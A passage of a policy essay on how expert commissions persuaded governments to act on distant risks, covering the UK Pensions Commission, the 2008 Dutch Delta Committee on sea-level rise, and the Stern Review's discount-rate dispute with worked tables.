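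The small team also provided continuity that the department lacked. According to an Institute for Government (2010) blog post about the seminar, the department had four secretaries of state in the same period, and many of the commission's staff later returned there to carry out the reforms.

### A first report without recommendations

The commission was at work by April 2003. By the summer of 2004 its members had agreed the outline of their recommendations, but they withheld it for more than a year. Their first report, *Pensions: Challenges and Choices*, published in October 2004, set out evidence and options but made no specific proposals. "The report is long and full of facts. That is deliberate," Turner said at its launch, as quoted in Brightmine's *Commission report sets out framework for pensions debate*. With an election due within months, the commissioners asked politicians not to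 rule any option out, according to *Political comment*, a column in the pensions magazine IPE.

The analysts went back to original data and built their own models, including the first that could project people's future pensions under different assumptions. Nobody had collected figures on pensions among ethnic minorities, so the team assembled a 420-slide pack.

The Commission started from the fact that people were living longer. In 1980, pension policymakers expected a man turning 65 in 2005 to live another fourteen years. By 2005 the estimate was nineteen, as Turner (2005) told the annual congress of British trade unions in *Address by the Chair of the Pensions Commission*. The official forecast for 2050 was twenty-two, and many experts thought it too low. In 2050 there would be about two people of working age for each person over 65, compared with four in 2005.

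Turner showed that under existing plans, public spending on pensioners would rise only from 6.2 to 6.4 per cent of national income by 2050, while the share of adults over 65 would grow by about 45 per cent. Spending 1.03 times as large a share of national income on 1.45 times as large a share of adults would leave the average pensioner with nearly 30 per cent less, relative to average earnings, than in 2005.

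A country in that position has four options, which it can combine. It can let pensioners grow poorer relative to workers, raise taxes, save more, or work longer. Anyone who rejected a later pension age had to choose among the other three. Turner told the unions that nobody was clever enough to design a policy that avoided the choice.

The commission's finding that most shaped the proposals was that the share of private-sector workers relying entirely on the state for their pension had grown from 46 per cent to 54 per cent by 2004. Personal finance journalists worried about the loss of final-salary schemes, which the commissioners thought mattered mainly to the top tenth. The commissioners also found that there had never been a golden age of pensions.

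Some of the other numbers were open to dispute. The number of people saving too little depended on how much the commissioners decided was enough. They proposed a retirement income of 80 per cent of earnings for the lowest paid, two-thirds for average earners and half for the highest paid, and concluded that between 9.6 and 12 million people would fall short. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Security in retirement* (2006), the government's formal response to the commission, put the number at 7 million, using newer data that included savings other than pensions.

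Specialists were also divided on the quality of the work. Nicholas Barr, an economist at the London School of Economics, called the data a "wonderful treasure trove" and the diagnosis correct, then set out his own remedies in *Pensions* (Barr, 2005). The Pensions Policy Institute (2005), a research body, spent much of its response on gaps in the report, including over-simple assumptions and policy questions it had not addressed. Three of the four participants who completed an Institute for Government questionnaire still described the evidence as contested. The commission therefore won agreement on the diagnosis without settling every figure. This was enough because the remedy was much the same whether 7 million or 12 million people were saving too little.

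Consultation ran until the end of January 2005. The commissioners explained their analysis to interested groups in seminars, presenting the situation as the result of many separate decisions over decades and blaming nobody for it. Brightmine's *Responses to Turner reveal consensus for state pension reform* reported that respondents agreed on the need to keep future pensioners out of poverty and on state pension reform as the essential starting point. The organisations consulted were therefore asking the commissioners to take up a subject the Treasury had tried to keep them away from.

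Dividing the work in two also made it harder for an organisation that had endorsed the diagnosis in January to argue for doing nothing in November, though it could still object to its share of the cost.

A fair objection is that the commissioners had largely settled on a remedy before they invited comment on the facts, and that their choice of facts led towards it. A report built around the closure of final-salary schemes would have supported a different remedy. In their defence, they published their spreadsheets, so critics could check the work and propose something different.

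### How a small yearly charge takes 30 per cent of a pension

Pension companies had long complained that they could not afford to serve small firms, and the commissioners found the complaint justified. The pension company has to sell the scheme to the employer, set it up and administer an account for each worker, and in a small firm these costs fall on a few small pots of money. This led to a yearly charge of 1.5 to 2 per cent of the savings, compared with 0.1 per cent in the very large scheme run by Unilever, the consumer goods company. A separate study by Harrison and Byrne, published at about the same time, also found that pension companies were withdrawing from small and medium-sized firms.

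A charge of 1.5 per cent adds up because the provider takes it from the whole fund every year. A pound that a worker pays in at 25 and takes out at 65 is charged forty times. Each charge leaves 98.5 per cent, and 0.985 to the power of 40 is 0.55, so the worker loses 45 per cent of what the pound would have become. A pound paid in at 55 is charged only ten times and loses 14 per cent.

The loss on a whole pension falls between these figures. Suppose a worker pays in £1,000 at the end of each year for forty years and the investments grow by 4 per cent a year after inflation. If g is the growth rate after the charge, the final fund is £1,000 × ((1 + g)⁴⁰ − 1) / g.

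| Yearly charge | Growth after charge | Fund after forty years | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | £95,000 | – |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | £92,800 | 2% |
| 0.3% | 3.7% | £88,600 | 7% |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | £67,400 | 29% |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | £60,400 | 36% |

The participants' own figure, a loss of 30 per cent, matches the lower end of the range for small employers. The commission wanted a national scheme with a charge of about 0.3 per cent. In this example, that would leave the worker with £21,000 more than a charge of 1.5 per cent would. The department later estimated, on its own assumptions, that lower charges could increase people's funds by up to about 25 per cent.

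Nobody was selling pensions to these workers because of the high costs, and few of the workers were looking for one. The commission found that about 0.5 per cent of the population decided how much to save by weighing future income against present spending, as economists often assume people do. Everyone else had a pension because the state had enrolled them, it came with the job, or a salesman had persuaded them.

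The commissioners concluded that employers should enrol workers automatically and let them opt out. Some evidence already existed that this raised membership. *Making automatic enrolment work* (Johnson, Yeandle and Boulding, 2010), a review for the department, cites a survey of British private firms with at least twenty employees. Average membership was 60 per cent where firms enrolled workers automatically and 41 per cent where workers had to apply. The two groups of firms may have differed in other ways, so stronger evidence comes from American companies that switched to automatic enrolment. Among their staff three months into the job, membership rose from between 20 and 40 per cent to around 90 per cent.

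Some people who gave evidence wanted the government to make saving compulsory. Turner replied to the unions that Australia had compulsory saving and still had high charges. Compulsion would also have forced some people to save more than they needed, or in a form that did not suit them.

### Sharing out the cost

The commissioners published their second report on 30 November 2005. They proposed that employers automatically enrol workers without a pension scheme into a new national one. Workers would pay in 4 per cent of a band of their earnings, employers would pay in 3 per cent, and tax relief would add 1 per cent. The commissioners calculated that a person on median earnings who saved this 8 per cent for about forty years would retire on at least 45 per cent of those earnings, including the state pension.

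The plan could not work without changes to the state pension. Pensioners on means-tested support had once lost a pound of benefit for every pound of private pension. A newer benefit, Pension Credit, had softened this rule, but under existing policy more and more people would depend on means-tested help. Turner explained years later in *Reforms to last a lifetime* that the government would have been nudging low-paid workers into savings that were partly offset by lost benefits when they retired. The commissioners therefore wanted the basic pension to rise with earnings again by 2010. To limit the cost, they proposed raising the pension age to between 67 and 69 by 2050. Public spending on pensioners would still grow from 6.2 per cent of national income to between 7.5 and 8 per cent by 2045, according to a conference paper published by the FCA, the British financial regulator.

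Each of the powerful parties had to accept something it had resisted. Employers had to make compulsory contributions, though small firms gained access to a cheap scheme for the first time. The unions had to accept a later pension age, which was especially hard on manual workers, in exchange for the employers' money and a better state pension. The Treasury had to pay for linking the state pension to earnings, which Brown thought unaffordable. The CBI told its members that the choice was to pay now or pay later. The engineering employers also backed the plan, as did the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. Drake's position there helped.

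None of them gave up lobbying. The TUC went on campaigning for a more generous state pension. In February 2006 the CBI asked for employers, as well as workers, to have the right to opt out, and for subsidies to small firms costing about £500 million a year. If ministers had agreed to the first request, the unions would have lost the main thing they received for accepting a later pension age. The parts of the package depended on each other, so ministers had a good reason to refuse changes to any one of them.

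The sacrifices were shared less evenly than they appeared. Turner had warned the unions that compulsory employer contributions come out of cash wages in the long run, so workers would probably bear much of the employers' share. The Treasury's burden was real, however, because the government projected that in 2050 its changes to the state pension and pensioner benefits would cost 3.6 per cent of national income, while the later pension age would recover only 1 per cent.

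Younger people also bore more of the costs. Under the timetable the government chose, the pension age would start to rise beyond 65 only in 2024, so the rise did not affect anyone older than about 47 in 2006. That was unfair to younger workers in one sense, since they would pay for existing pensioners while saving more for themselves. The timetable also gave people nearing retirement, who tend to follow pension policy most closely, little reason to oppose the plan.

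### Days of public argument

The later pension age was the proposal most likely to anger voters. The Department for Work and Pensions tested it at events where about 300 people at a time spent a day on the subject. The department ran these events itself, though accounts often credit them to the commission. Polling beforehand found that 80 per cent of participants doubted the need for a later pension age. The Institute for Government reports that they had changed their minds by the end of the day, after working through the alternatives, but it does not say how many did.

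The largest event was National Pensions Day, on 18 March 2006, when more than 1,000 people met in six cities linked by satellite. The firm that organised it wrote an account, published by AQR (2006), an association of market researchers. Participants watched presentations and videos, argued in small groups with a facilitator, and voted with keypads so researchers could measure how opinions changed as people learned more. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, the organisers had recruited twelve citizens to try out the materials beforehand.

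Participants at these meetings had to find a combination of higher taxes, poorer pensioners and a later pension age that added up, as the commission had asked politicians and lobby groups to do. In an ordinary opinion poll, people can reject all three.

The meetings are limited evidence of public opinion. The department had prepared the materials with the research firm, ministers attended to make their case, and participants who changed their minds that Saturday may have changed them back after a week of press coverage. A thousand people also cannot show that opinion had shifted across the country. Participedia concludes that nobody can establish how much the events influenced the law. Their most likely effect was to show ministers that a cross-section of voters would accept a later pension age if shown the alternatives.

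The press also mattered, and the commissioners put effort into it, dealing closely with Nicholas Timmins of the *Financial Times*. A representative of the charity Age UK called him the fourth member of the commission. James Purnell, who became pensions minister in May 2006, recalled that the idea of working longer moved from the front page to page three and then deep into the paper as it became less controversial.

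### How the government decided

Before the second report, officials in the department had regarded the earnings link and a higher pension age as ruled out. Brightmine's *Turner report recommends raising state pension age* records that the main findings leaked before publication and that journalists speculated that the government would ignore them. The day after publication, the commissioners had to explain their cost estimates in more detail. They stayed on for some months to answer criticism and published a short third report in April 2006.

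The decisive argument was inside the government, where the Treasury wanted to lead its own pensions reform. John Hutton, the work and pensions secretary since November 2005, refused to compromise with it. Blair spent five to six hours a week on pensions in the run-up to the final negotiations and mastered the detail. The commissioners made some concessions, but Purnell estimated that they kept about 90 per cent of what they had proposed.

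| Subject | What the commission proposed | What the government accepted in May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| State pension age | 67 to 69 by 2050 | 68 by 2046, in three steps |
| Basic pension linked to earnings | By 2010 | In 2012 if affordable, and by the end of the next parliament at the latest |
| Workplace saving | Automatic enrolment in a national scheme for workers without an employer's scheme | Automatic enrolment from 2012 in the employer's scheme or a new low-cost account |
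| Contributions | 4% from workers, 3% from employers, 1% from tax relief | The same |
| People with gaps in their work record, mostly women | A full pension for everyone over 75, based on residence | A full pension after 30 years of work or caring |

The second row shows the Treasury's influence. Ministers promised the earnings link but made its date depend on the public finances. The unions and employers had agreed to the package on the understanding that the state would do its part, so this condition was the weakest point in the settlement.

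### Competing explanations

The Institute for Government gives most of the credit to the commission's design, especially its small size, independence, command of the data and two separate stages. The University of Bath reached similar conclusions from interviews with people including Blair and Brown. In a report published with Nest Insight and quoted by Pensions Expert, the university called the reforms "inconceivable" without the commission.

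For *Statecraft and incremental change* (2021), Massala and Pearce interviewed thirty people involved and found that the plan succeeded partly because it kept the usual British arrangement, in which the state pays a modest basic pension and private savings supply the rest. Both main parties could accept that, and no large institution had to disappear. Politicians then introduced the changes gradually over many years, which reduced opposition from interest groups and kept the reforms out of electoral competition. Massala and Pearce think this approach also ruled out more ambitious reforms before anyone had seriously considered them. The historian Hugh Pemberton complained at the time that only 2 of the second report's 460 pages covered how the system had come about, although the commissioners had found that history highly constraining.

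Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the reforms. The seminar participants had worked on the policy and were proud of it. Nest Insight, which helped to fund Massala and Pearce's research, is part of the pension scheme that the reforms created. Pearce now sits on the second Pensions Commission, which the government has appointed to finish the first one's work. The accounts are detailed and consistent, but none of these researchers set out to examine whether a different process would have worked as well.

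One reader of the Institute for Government's blog post admired the analysis but thought that six months would have been enough to make the case, and that the rest was "displacement activity" while Blair and Brown refused to settle their quarrel. The timetable partly supports him, since the commissioners knew the outline of their answer by the summer of 2004. But if they had published it then, it would have come out less than a year before an election, while the prime minister and Chancellor were still at odds and before any union or employers' body was prepared for it. The commissioners used the extra time mainly to win agreement.

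That advantage was accidental. Ministers had set the late date to avoid the subject, so the main report came out about six months after the 2005 election, when the government still had most of its term to recover from an unpopular decision. A commission on a slow-moving risk can choose to report soon after an election for the same reason.

Blair's personal effort is harder to copy. All four participants who answered the Institute's questionnaire named him as the originator of the policy and said he had a strong, long-term commitment to it. President Obama gave his fiscal commission only lukewarm support, and the contrast fits Tama's view that a commission needs a champion inside government. Pearce said in a conversation about the research (Pearce and Sandbrook, in *Pension Reforms in the UK*) that a new commission could probably copy the first one's size, membership and widened remit, but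 could not count on the politicians.

The case that the commission changed pension policy is fairly strong. Before it reported, the Department for Work and Pensions had ruled out the two most important changes to the state pension, and the Treasury opposed one of them to the end. The measures ministers accepted followed the report closely. Some reform was likely anyway, because the Treasury had its own plans and the main lobby groups already wanted a better state pension. The commission deserves most credit for combining a later pension age, an earnings link and automatic enrolment in a package that rival interests would accept.

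### What the participants thought they got wrong

At the 2010 seminar the participants also discussed their mistakes. After the financial crash, they wondered whether they had thought enough about the danger of tying individuals' pensions to the stock market. Some asked whether they had been too cautious, because the government elected that year was moving faster on the pension age and on simplification. They might also have covered public employees' pensions, or the link between pensions and social care.

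The commissioners also regretted some details of the new savings scheme. They thought they had conceded too much to the pensions industry on the maximum that workers could pay in and on moving money between schemes. As a result, people who changed jobs collected several small pots and could not easily combine them. The commissioners had also given too little thought to how the national scheme would start up and who would fund it.

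Working around the Treasury's restriction on the remit took time, made the proposals more complicated than necessary, and exhausted the people involved. A less skilled or less patient chair might have obeyed the restriction and produced a report on private savings that left out half the problem.

They also thought they had spent too much effort on lobby groups and too little on the political parties. They had talked to David Willetts for the Conservatives and to David Laws and Steve Webb for the Liberal Democrats, but they kept having to go back and persuade the parties again. This was a serious gap because the reform would not take full effect until the 2040s, and the parties then in opposition would be in office for some of those years.

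## Describing a distant danger so that governments act: the Dutch Delta Committee of 2008

The Dutch Delta Committee had a harder job than the Pensions Commission, which asked people to think about their own old age. The committee asked people to pay for protection against a sea level that most of them would not live to see. The Dutch cabinet appointed it in September 2007, more than fifty years after the last major flood from the sea. A year later the committee proposed extra spending of 1 to 1.5 billion euros a year until 2100, and the cabinet endorsed its plan. Researchers have credited much of this success to how the committee described the danger, but its critics objected to that description.

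### Why the cabinet acted without a flood

In February 1953 a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the south-west of the Netherlands, and the government set up the first Delta Committee within the month. Half a century later, Dutch engineers still worked to standards based on its advice. The second committee's report, *Working together with water* (Deltacommissie, 2008), cites an official 2006 audit in which 24 per cent of the main flood defences failed those standards and inspectors could not judge another 32 per cent. Nearly nine million people lived in the low-lying areas behind the main defences.

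Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, which the Centre for Public Impact's case study *The Delta Act* describes as a warning to low-lying countries. Well-known Dutch professors had also been pressing the issue on television. The ministry's own reasons were more practical. It had a programme to prepare the rivers for climate change up to 2100 but nothing similar for the coast, and it argued that the longer the country waited, the less space would be left for new defences.

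The ministry asked the committee to advise on sea-level rise until 2100–2200, its consequences for the coast, and strategies that would also benefit society in other ways. The report was due by April 2008 but came out in September. The committee's official name was the Committee on Sustainable Coastal Development, but it reported as the Delta Committee, which linked it to the 1953 flood.

Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, chaired the nine-member committee. Its members included the climate scientist Pavel Kabat, the coastal engineer Marcel Stive, the economist Jaap van Duijn, the journalist Tracy Metz and a mayor, Andries Heidema. Koos van Oord came from the dredging industry, which stood to gain from the committee's later advice to put more sand on the coast.

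Like the Pensions Commission, the committee stretched its remit. The ministry had said that advising on the rivers was not the committee's main task. The members decided that the coast, the rivers and the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, formed one system, and produced a plan for all three. The ministry had also wanted a range of policies matched to different rates of sea-level rise, but the committee offered a single programme.

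### Where the sea levels came from

The committee advised the country to prepare for a rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and 2 to 4 metres by 2200. The evidence came from Vellinga, Katsman and colleagues (2008), in *Onderzoek naar bovengrensscenario's voor klimaatverandering voor overstromingsbescherming van Nederland*, a study of upper-limit climate scenarios by about twenty Dutch and foreign scientists. For the Dutch coast in 2100, the committee used these components:

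| Source of the rise by 2100 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sea water expanding as it warms | 12 cm | 49 cm |
| Extra expansion near the Dutch coast | −5 cm | 20 cm |
| Melting glaciers | 7 cm | 18 cm |
| Antarctic ice | −1 cm | 41 cm |
| Greenland ice | 13 cm | 22 cm |
| Committee's combined range | 55 cm | 120 cm |
| With about 10 cm of sinking land | 65 cm | 130 cm |

The five high values add up to 150 centimetres, but the sea would rise that much only if every component reached its high value. The committee therefore combined the ranges by what it called nonlinear summation. The usual rule for combining independent uncertainties gives almost exactly the same result. The midpoints of the five ranges add up to 88 centimetres, and the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths is 31 centimetres, so the combined range is 57 to 119 centimetres.

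However, these uncertainties are partly linked. A hotter world would raise several of the components together, so 1.3 metres was not a firm ceiling. The report also mentions estimates of 1.4 to 1.9 metres by 2100, based on the last warm period, about 122,000 years ago.

In 2006 the Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, had published scenarios in which the sea rose 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. Adding the 10 centimetres the committee allowed for sinking land gives 45 to 95, compared with the committee's 65 to 130. KNMI had assumed warming of 2 or 4°C, while the committee allowed for 6°C, which would result from very heavy use of fossil fuels. The committee also put Antarctica's largest contribution at 41 centimetres instead of 17, because recent observations showed parts of the ice sheet moving and nobody could predict whether the movement would slow down or speed up.

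For 2050 the committee used KNMI's scenarios, which gave 20 to 40 centimetres of sea level rise, including sinking land. It said measures based on those scenarios did not need to change in the short term, so its high figures for later years had little bearing on what engineers had to build in the next few decades.

### The plan and its price

The main proposal was to make flood protection ten times stronger in every area behind dikes by 2050. Dutch standards set how rare an event the defences must withstand. On the Rhine, they had to withstand a flow expected once in 1,250 years, so the chance of at least one larger flow in an eighty-year lifetime was about 6 per cent. A standard of once in 12,500 years would cut that to 0.6 per cent. One reason for the change did not depend on sea level rise, which was that the population and wealth behind the dikes had grown enormously since the 1960s.

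The committee wanted the government to keep widening the beaches with sand from the North Sea and to prepare the Rhine for a flow of 18,000 cubic metres a second instead of 16,000. It proposed raising the water level of the IJsselmeer by up to 1.5 metres, so that the lake could still drain into a higher sea and store more fresh water. Rotterdam would get barriers that could close it off from both sea and river. A new Delta Act would secure money and leadership for the work.

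The plan would cost an extra 1.2 to 1.6 billion euros a year until 2050 and 0.9 to 1.5 billion after that. The first figure was between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of national income, which was about 550 billion at the time. The government's environmental planning agency, PBL, also thought protection was affordable. In *Investeren in de toekomst*, it put existing spending at about 0.15 per cent of national product and thought the country could afford to double that if sea-level rise was extreme.

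The committee compared these costs with the potential damage from flooding, which it put at about 190 billion euros, rising to 3,700 billion in 2100 if the country took no measures. The 2100 figure assumed a sea level rise of 1.5 metres, which is more than the committee's own upper limit, and much of the increase in damage came from economic growth, which leaves more for a flood to destroy. The committee called such calculations highly uncertain.

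### A crisis story without a crisis

*How the Second Delta Committee Set the Agenda for Climate Adaptation Policy* (Verduijn, Meijerink and Leroy, 2012) is the fullest study of how the committee won support. It is a single case study that divides a frame into a definition of the problem, its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. It examines which framing strategies the committee used and how far the media, the public and politicians accepted each part of the committee's frame.

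Researchers found that the committee presented its work as part of the wider story of adapting to climate change and appealed to the Dutch sense of being a people who live with water. The report opens with a poem about being born by the water, and its subtitle comes from the monument on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that created the IJsselmeer.

The committee also created a sense of urgency and shared effort. Veerman wrote in the foreword that "the threat is not acute, but our mandate is nevertheless urgent". The committee treated flood safety as a collective good and a government responsibility, which left no region or group to blame.

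Verduijn and colleagues also found a crisis narrative, although there was no crisis, and it was stronger in the publicity than in the report. Veerman wrote that there was "absolutely no reason for panic", and the Delta Committee told journalists in its press release, *Working with water* (2008), that the delta was safe. But in its public appearances the committee invoked the 1953 flood and New Orleans and spoke of water as an enemy, although its report was about working together with water. It launched the report on national television with a film, and a commentator in the newspaper *Trouw* called the event Veerman's PR show.

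When the report came out, parties across parliament and most of the press praised it. The cabinet sent parliament its first response nine days later, on 12 September, in a letter that is the first document in the file on the Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Deltaprogramma* (2008). The government later endorsed the committee's vision in its water policy, the *National Water Plan*. In the autumn of 2008 a columnist repeated the committee's figures in *Eigen land eerst* and concluded that the country's survival was at stake, but he noted that the government's new budget papers gave the matter much lower priority.

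Verduijn and colleagues concluded that the committee had put climate adaptation on the agenda, persuaded the media, the public and politicians to accept most of its frame, and turned its recommendations into policy "to a certain degree". The claim about the public is the weakest. The committee wrote that people took protection for granted and did not see it as urgent. The Centre for Public Impact cites inquiries in which most people had no interest in discussing water because they trusted the authorities to deal with it. The public may therefore have accepted the plan more from confidence in Dutch engineers than from alarm.

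A single case also can't show how much the framing mattered, because other conditions helped the committee. The cabinet had already announced more ambitious water policies in 2007 and had chosen the committee's subject. The defences were visibly below standard, and the cost was modest. Still, Tama found that governments adopt far fewer proposals from commissions appointed without a crisis, and framing is a plausible part of the reason the Dutch government responded so quickly.

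The committee's method would also be hard to copy. It had no crisis of its own, but it could point to the 1953 flood, which older voters remembered and every Dutch school taught. De Boer, Wardekker and colleagues (2011), in *Frames in climate change communication and decision-making (IC10)*, classed the report as a "proximal" view of prevention, meaning that it brought the danger close to home, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* as a distant one. Most slow-moving risks have no comparable disaster to point to, and a commission that invents one will probably lose its readers' trust.

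### Between science and politics

A 2013 study by Daan Boezeman, Vink and Pieter Leroy, included in Vink's *Navigating frames* (2015), gives a different explanation. It treats the committee as a boundary organisation, a body that works between science and politics and needs the trust of both. The study attributes the committee's influence to how it organised its work as well as how it told its story.

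The committee's members came from several of the groups it had to convince, so they could work through objections before publication. They held ten full meetings, some lasting several days, and agreed on a single text. To strengthen its standing with outsiders, the committee also ran workshops with officials, interest groups and young professionals, and recruited scientists with international reputations, including authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

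Leroy co-wrote both this study and the one on framing, so they are not independent evidence, but they explain different things. Without scientific backing, a frightening story from nine people would have been easy to dismiss, and a technical study of ice sheets would probably not have reached national television.

*Puzzling, powering and perpetuating* (Van der Steen, Chin-A-Fat and colleagues, 2016), which Vink also co-wrote, makes a similar distinction between working through uncertainty and gathering the power to act.

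A weakness of the arrangement was that the committee asked the scientists for the highest plausible sea levels, then presented their answer to a public that mostly wanted to know what was likely to happen. Pier Vellinga, who led the scientific study, had earlier called publicly for a new Delta Committee. This gave critics a reason to ask who had chosen the question, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

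### The dispute over the high figures

The agreement did not last long. An aquatic ecologist from Amsterdam attacked the report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, and academics in Wageningen and Delft followed. Some thought the committee had exaggerated the numbers and hidden the uncertainty. Others thought it had given too much money to nature and too little to dikes. Economists asked why the country should tighten its standards before it had met the existing ones.

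The most awkward critic for the committee was Wilco Hazeleger, a KNMI climate scientist who had contributed to Vellinga's study. He wrote in *NRC Handelsblad* in December 2008 that there was no need for such haste, because a rise of 1.3 metres would happen only in the worst-case scenario, which he considered about as unlikely as no change at all. He objected to how the committee had used the science he had helped to produce.

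The committee defended itself by arguing that planning for protection has to consider the upper range. It wrote in its report that the sea is unlikely to exceed the maximum values, but that today's decisions should not trap future generations if the climate changes more than expected. That September, Veerman and another member, the agricultural scientist Louise Fresco, argued in *de Volkskrant* that the delta could cope with even the blackest scenario. They added that the government could raise the IJsselmeer gradually and adjust its plans to the actual rise in sea level.

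This is a good argument for testing a plan against a high figure. If the Netherlands can stay habitable with a sea level rise of 4 metres, nobody needs to consider abandoning it. It is a weaker argument for making the high figure the headline, because readers will take a headline number as a forecast.

Ministers later made the same distinction. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said the extreme scenarios had suited the committee's question. It described the Delta Programme, its plan for carrying out the advice, as the sober translation, for which KNMI's scenarios were appropriate. According to a 2010 post on the climate blog Klimazwiebel, the committee's figures were meant to shock the nation and had surely helped to win political support. If so, the government kept that support after dropping the figures, which it could do fairly easily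 because the work planned up to 2050 had never depended on them.

### Using a worst case honestly

The committee's summary openly calls its numbers "plausible upper limits", but the statement that the sea was unlikely to exceed them comes on page 27, and the summary gives no lower forecast for comparison. The basis of the range is also unclear. The main text ties it to warming of 6°C, while the technical appendix ties it to anything from 2 to 6°C. The low end of 65 centimetres could therefore be the least that extreme warming would bring, or a rise that could also follow from much milder warming.

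"Unlikely" is also vague. The IPCC defines it as a chance of less than one in three. A reader of the Delta Committee's report could take it to mean 30 per cent or 1 per cent, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend. Nobody could have given a reliable probability for 2100, partly because the rise depended on how much coal and oil people would burn. But the committee could have written something like: "KNMI's scenarios give a rise of 45 to 95 centimetres by 2100. With extreme warming it could reach 1.3 metres. We can't say how probable that is, but we think a higher figure unlikely."

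The committee could also have said which decisions needed the high figure. Engineers can add more sand to a beach if the sea rises faster than they expected, so they don't have to choose a figure for 2100 now. A storm barrier is harder to adjust. The one that protects Rotterdam was designed to close about once in ten years. The committee expected it to close three times a year after a rise of 85 centimetres and seven times a year after 1.3 metres, and river water collects behind it each time. Land needed for a future river channel is also hard to recover once people have built houses on it. Unlikely outcomes deserve weight in such decisions because correcting a mistake would be slow and expensive.

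*Verkenning naar adaptatiestrategieën voor een hoge zeespiegelstijging* (2019), a Dutch study of how the country could adapt to a high sea level, returned to the range of 2 to 4 metres. It examined which measures the government might need to take in the following twenty years to keep its options open after 2080. A government can act on the findings without knowing how likely a rise of 4 metres is.

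## Putting a price on a distant risk: the Stern Review and its critics

The Delta Committee won support more with its picture of a rising sea than with its cost figures. Two years earlier, the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change had argued for action with a cost comparison that fits in one sentence. Economists then argued for years about one input to that comparison. Attempts to price AI risk face a similar problem, though different inputs matter most.

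### A review from inside the Treasury

Gordon Brown announced the review in July 2005 and asked Nicholas Stern to report to him and Tony Blair by the autumn of 2006. Stern was head of the Government Economic Service, the professional body for government economists. According to a history by LSE, where he now works, the remit covered the economics of moving to a low-carbon world economy, ways of adapting to a changing climate, and lessons for Britain's existing climate goals. It took the low-carbon move as its starting point and focused on timing, policies and institutions. Stern's team took submissions for three months, visited several countries and published nearly 700 pages on 30 October 2006.

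The Treasury published the Stern Review, and no opposition party or interest group chose any of its authors, though it has a reputation as an outside assessment. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had built one of the best-known models of the costs of climate change. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) pointed out that no independent experts had appraised the review's methods before publication, and said readers should view it as a political document. The Pensions Commission, by contrast, had kept ministers away from its drafts.

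The Stern Review also benefited from being written inside the Treasury. Finance ministries tend to resist expensive environmental proposals, so other finance ministers would have found a Treasury report calling for such spending harder to dismiss than one from an environment ministry.

### 5 to 20 per cent against 1 per cent

The Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5 per cent of world output each year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20 per cent or more if a wider range of risks were included. It estimated that keeping greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million would cost about 1 per cent of output a year. The concentration was about 430 parts per million at the time, up from 280 before the Industrial Revolution.

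To calculate the "now and forever" loss, the team estimated damage over several centuries and converted it into the constant yearly cut in consumption, starting immediately, that would reduce human welfare by the same amount. They did not expect losses on that scale in 2006. Nordhaus found that in one of their high-damage scenarios, average losses were below 1 per cent of output in 2050, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200, but the equivalent constant loss was 14.4 per cent. The constant loss can exceed the loss in 2200 only if losses after 2200 account for most of the total.

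The estimated cost of 1 per cent was also uncertain. In *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) put a range of three percentage points on either side of it, so the cost could be as high as 4 per cent, or there could be a gain. Another economist, John Weyant, thought the range extended to 10 per cent. Dietz and Stern replied that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide would then have to cost $1,000 on average. Their own figures imply about $280, since they put the total at 3.6 per cent of output when a tonne costs $100. They argued more broadly that the possible damage from climate change varied far more than the possible cost of preventing it.

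### How the discount rate works

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the discount rate.
- **δ** (delta) is the part of that rate due to the passing of time alone. At zero, the welfare of people born in 2200 counts as much as that of people alive now.
- **g** is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
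- **η** (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. He thought the only good reason to give future people's welfare less weight was that they might never exist. A δ of 0.1 per cent implies a chance of about 10 per cent that humanity dies out within a century. Soon afterwards, Nordhaus published a version of his model with a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2. With growth of 2 per cent, that gives a rate of 5.5 per cent, close to the return that investors earn on capital.

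The table shows what $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth today at several rates.

| Discount rate | Who used or favoured it | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 billion |
| 2% | Many academics in a 2018 survey | $138 billion |
| 3% | The US government, as a standard rate for climate damage | $52 billion |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | $4.7 billion |
| 7% | The first Trump administration, as an alternative to 3% | $1.2 billion |

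The present value of the damage is about fifty times as high at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. Two governments using these different rates could fully agree on the science and the cost of wind turbines but still disagree about whether to build them.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how much depended on this choice. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) imagined giving up 1 per cent of output now to prevent a loss of 5 per cent a century later. With Stern's values, each pound spent brings benefits worth £4.50. With a discount rate of 6 per cent and economic growth of 2 per cent, which Weitzman took as typical of Stern's critics, each pound brings benefits worth about 10 pence.

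### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus agreed with Stern that governments should put a price on carbon emissions, and thought the review's results were right in direction but not in size. He objected that the review's urgency came almost entirely from its discount rate. To test this, he ran his own model, DICE, three times and calculated the best carbon price each time.

| Run | δ | η | Best carbon price for 2005, per ton of carbon |
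|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual values | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's δ, with η adjusted to fit real interest and savings rates | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

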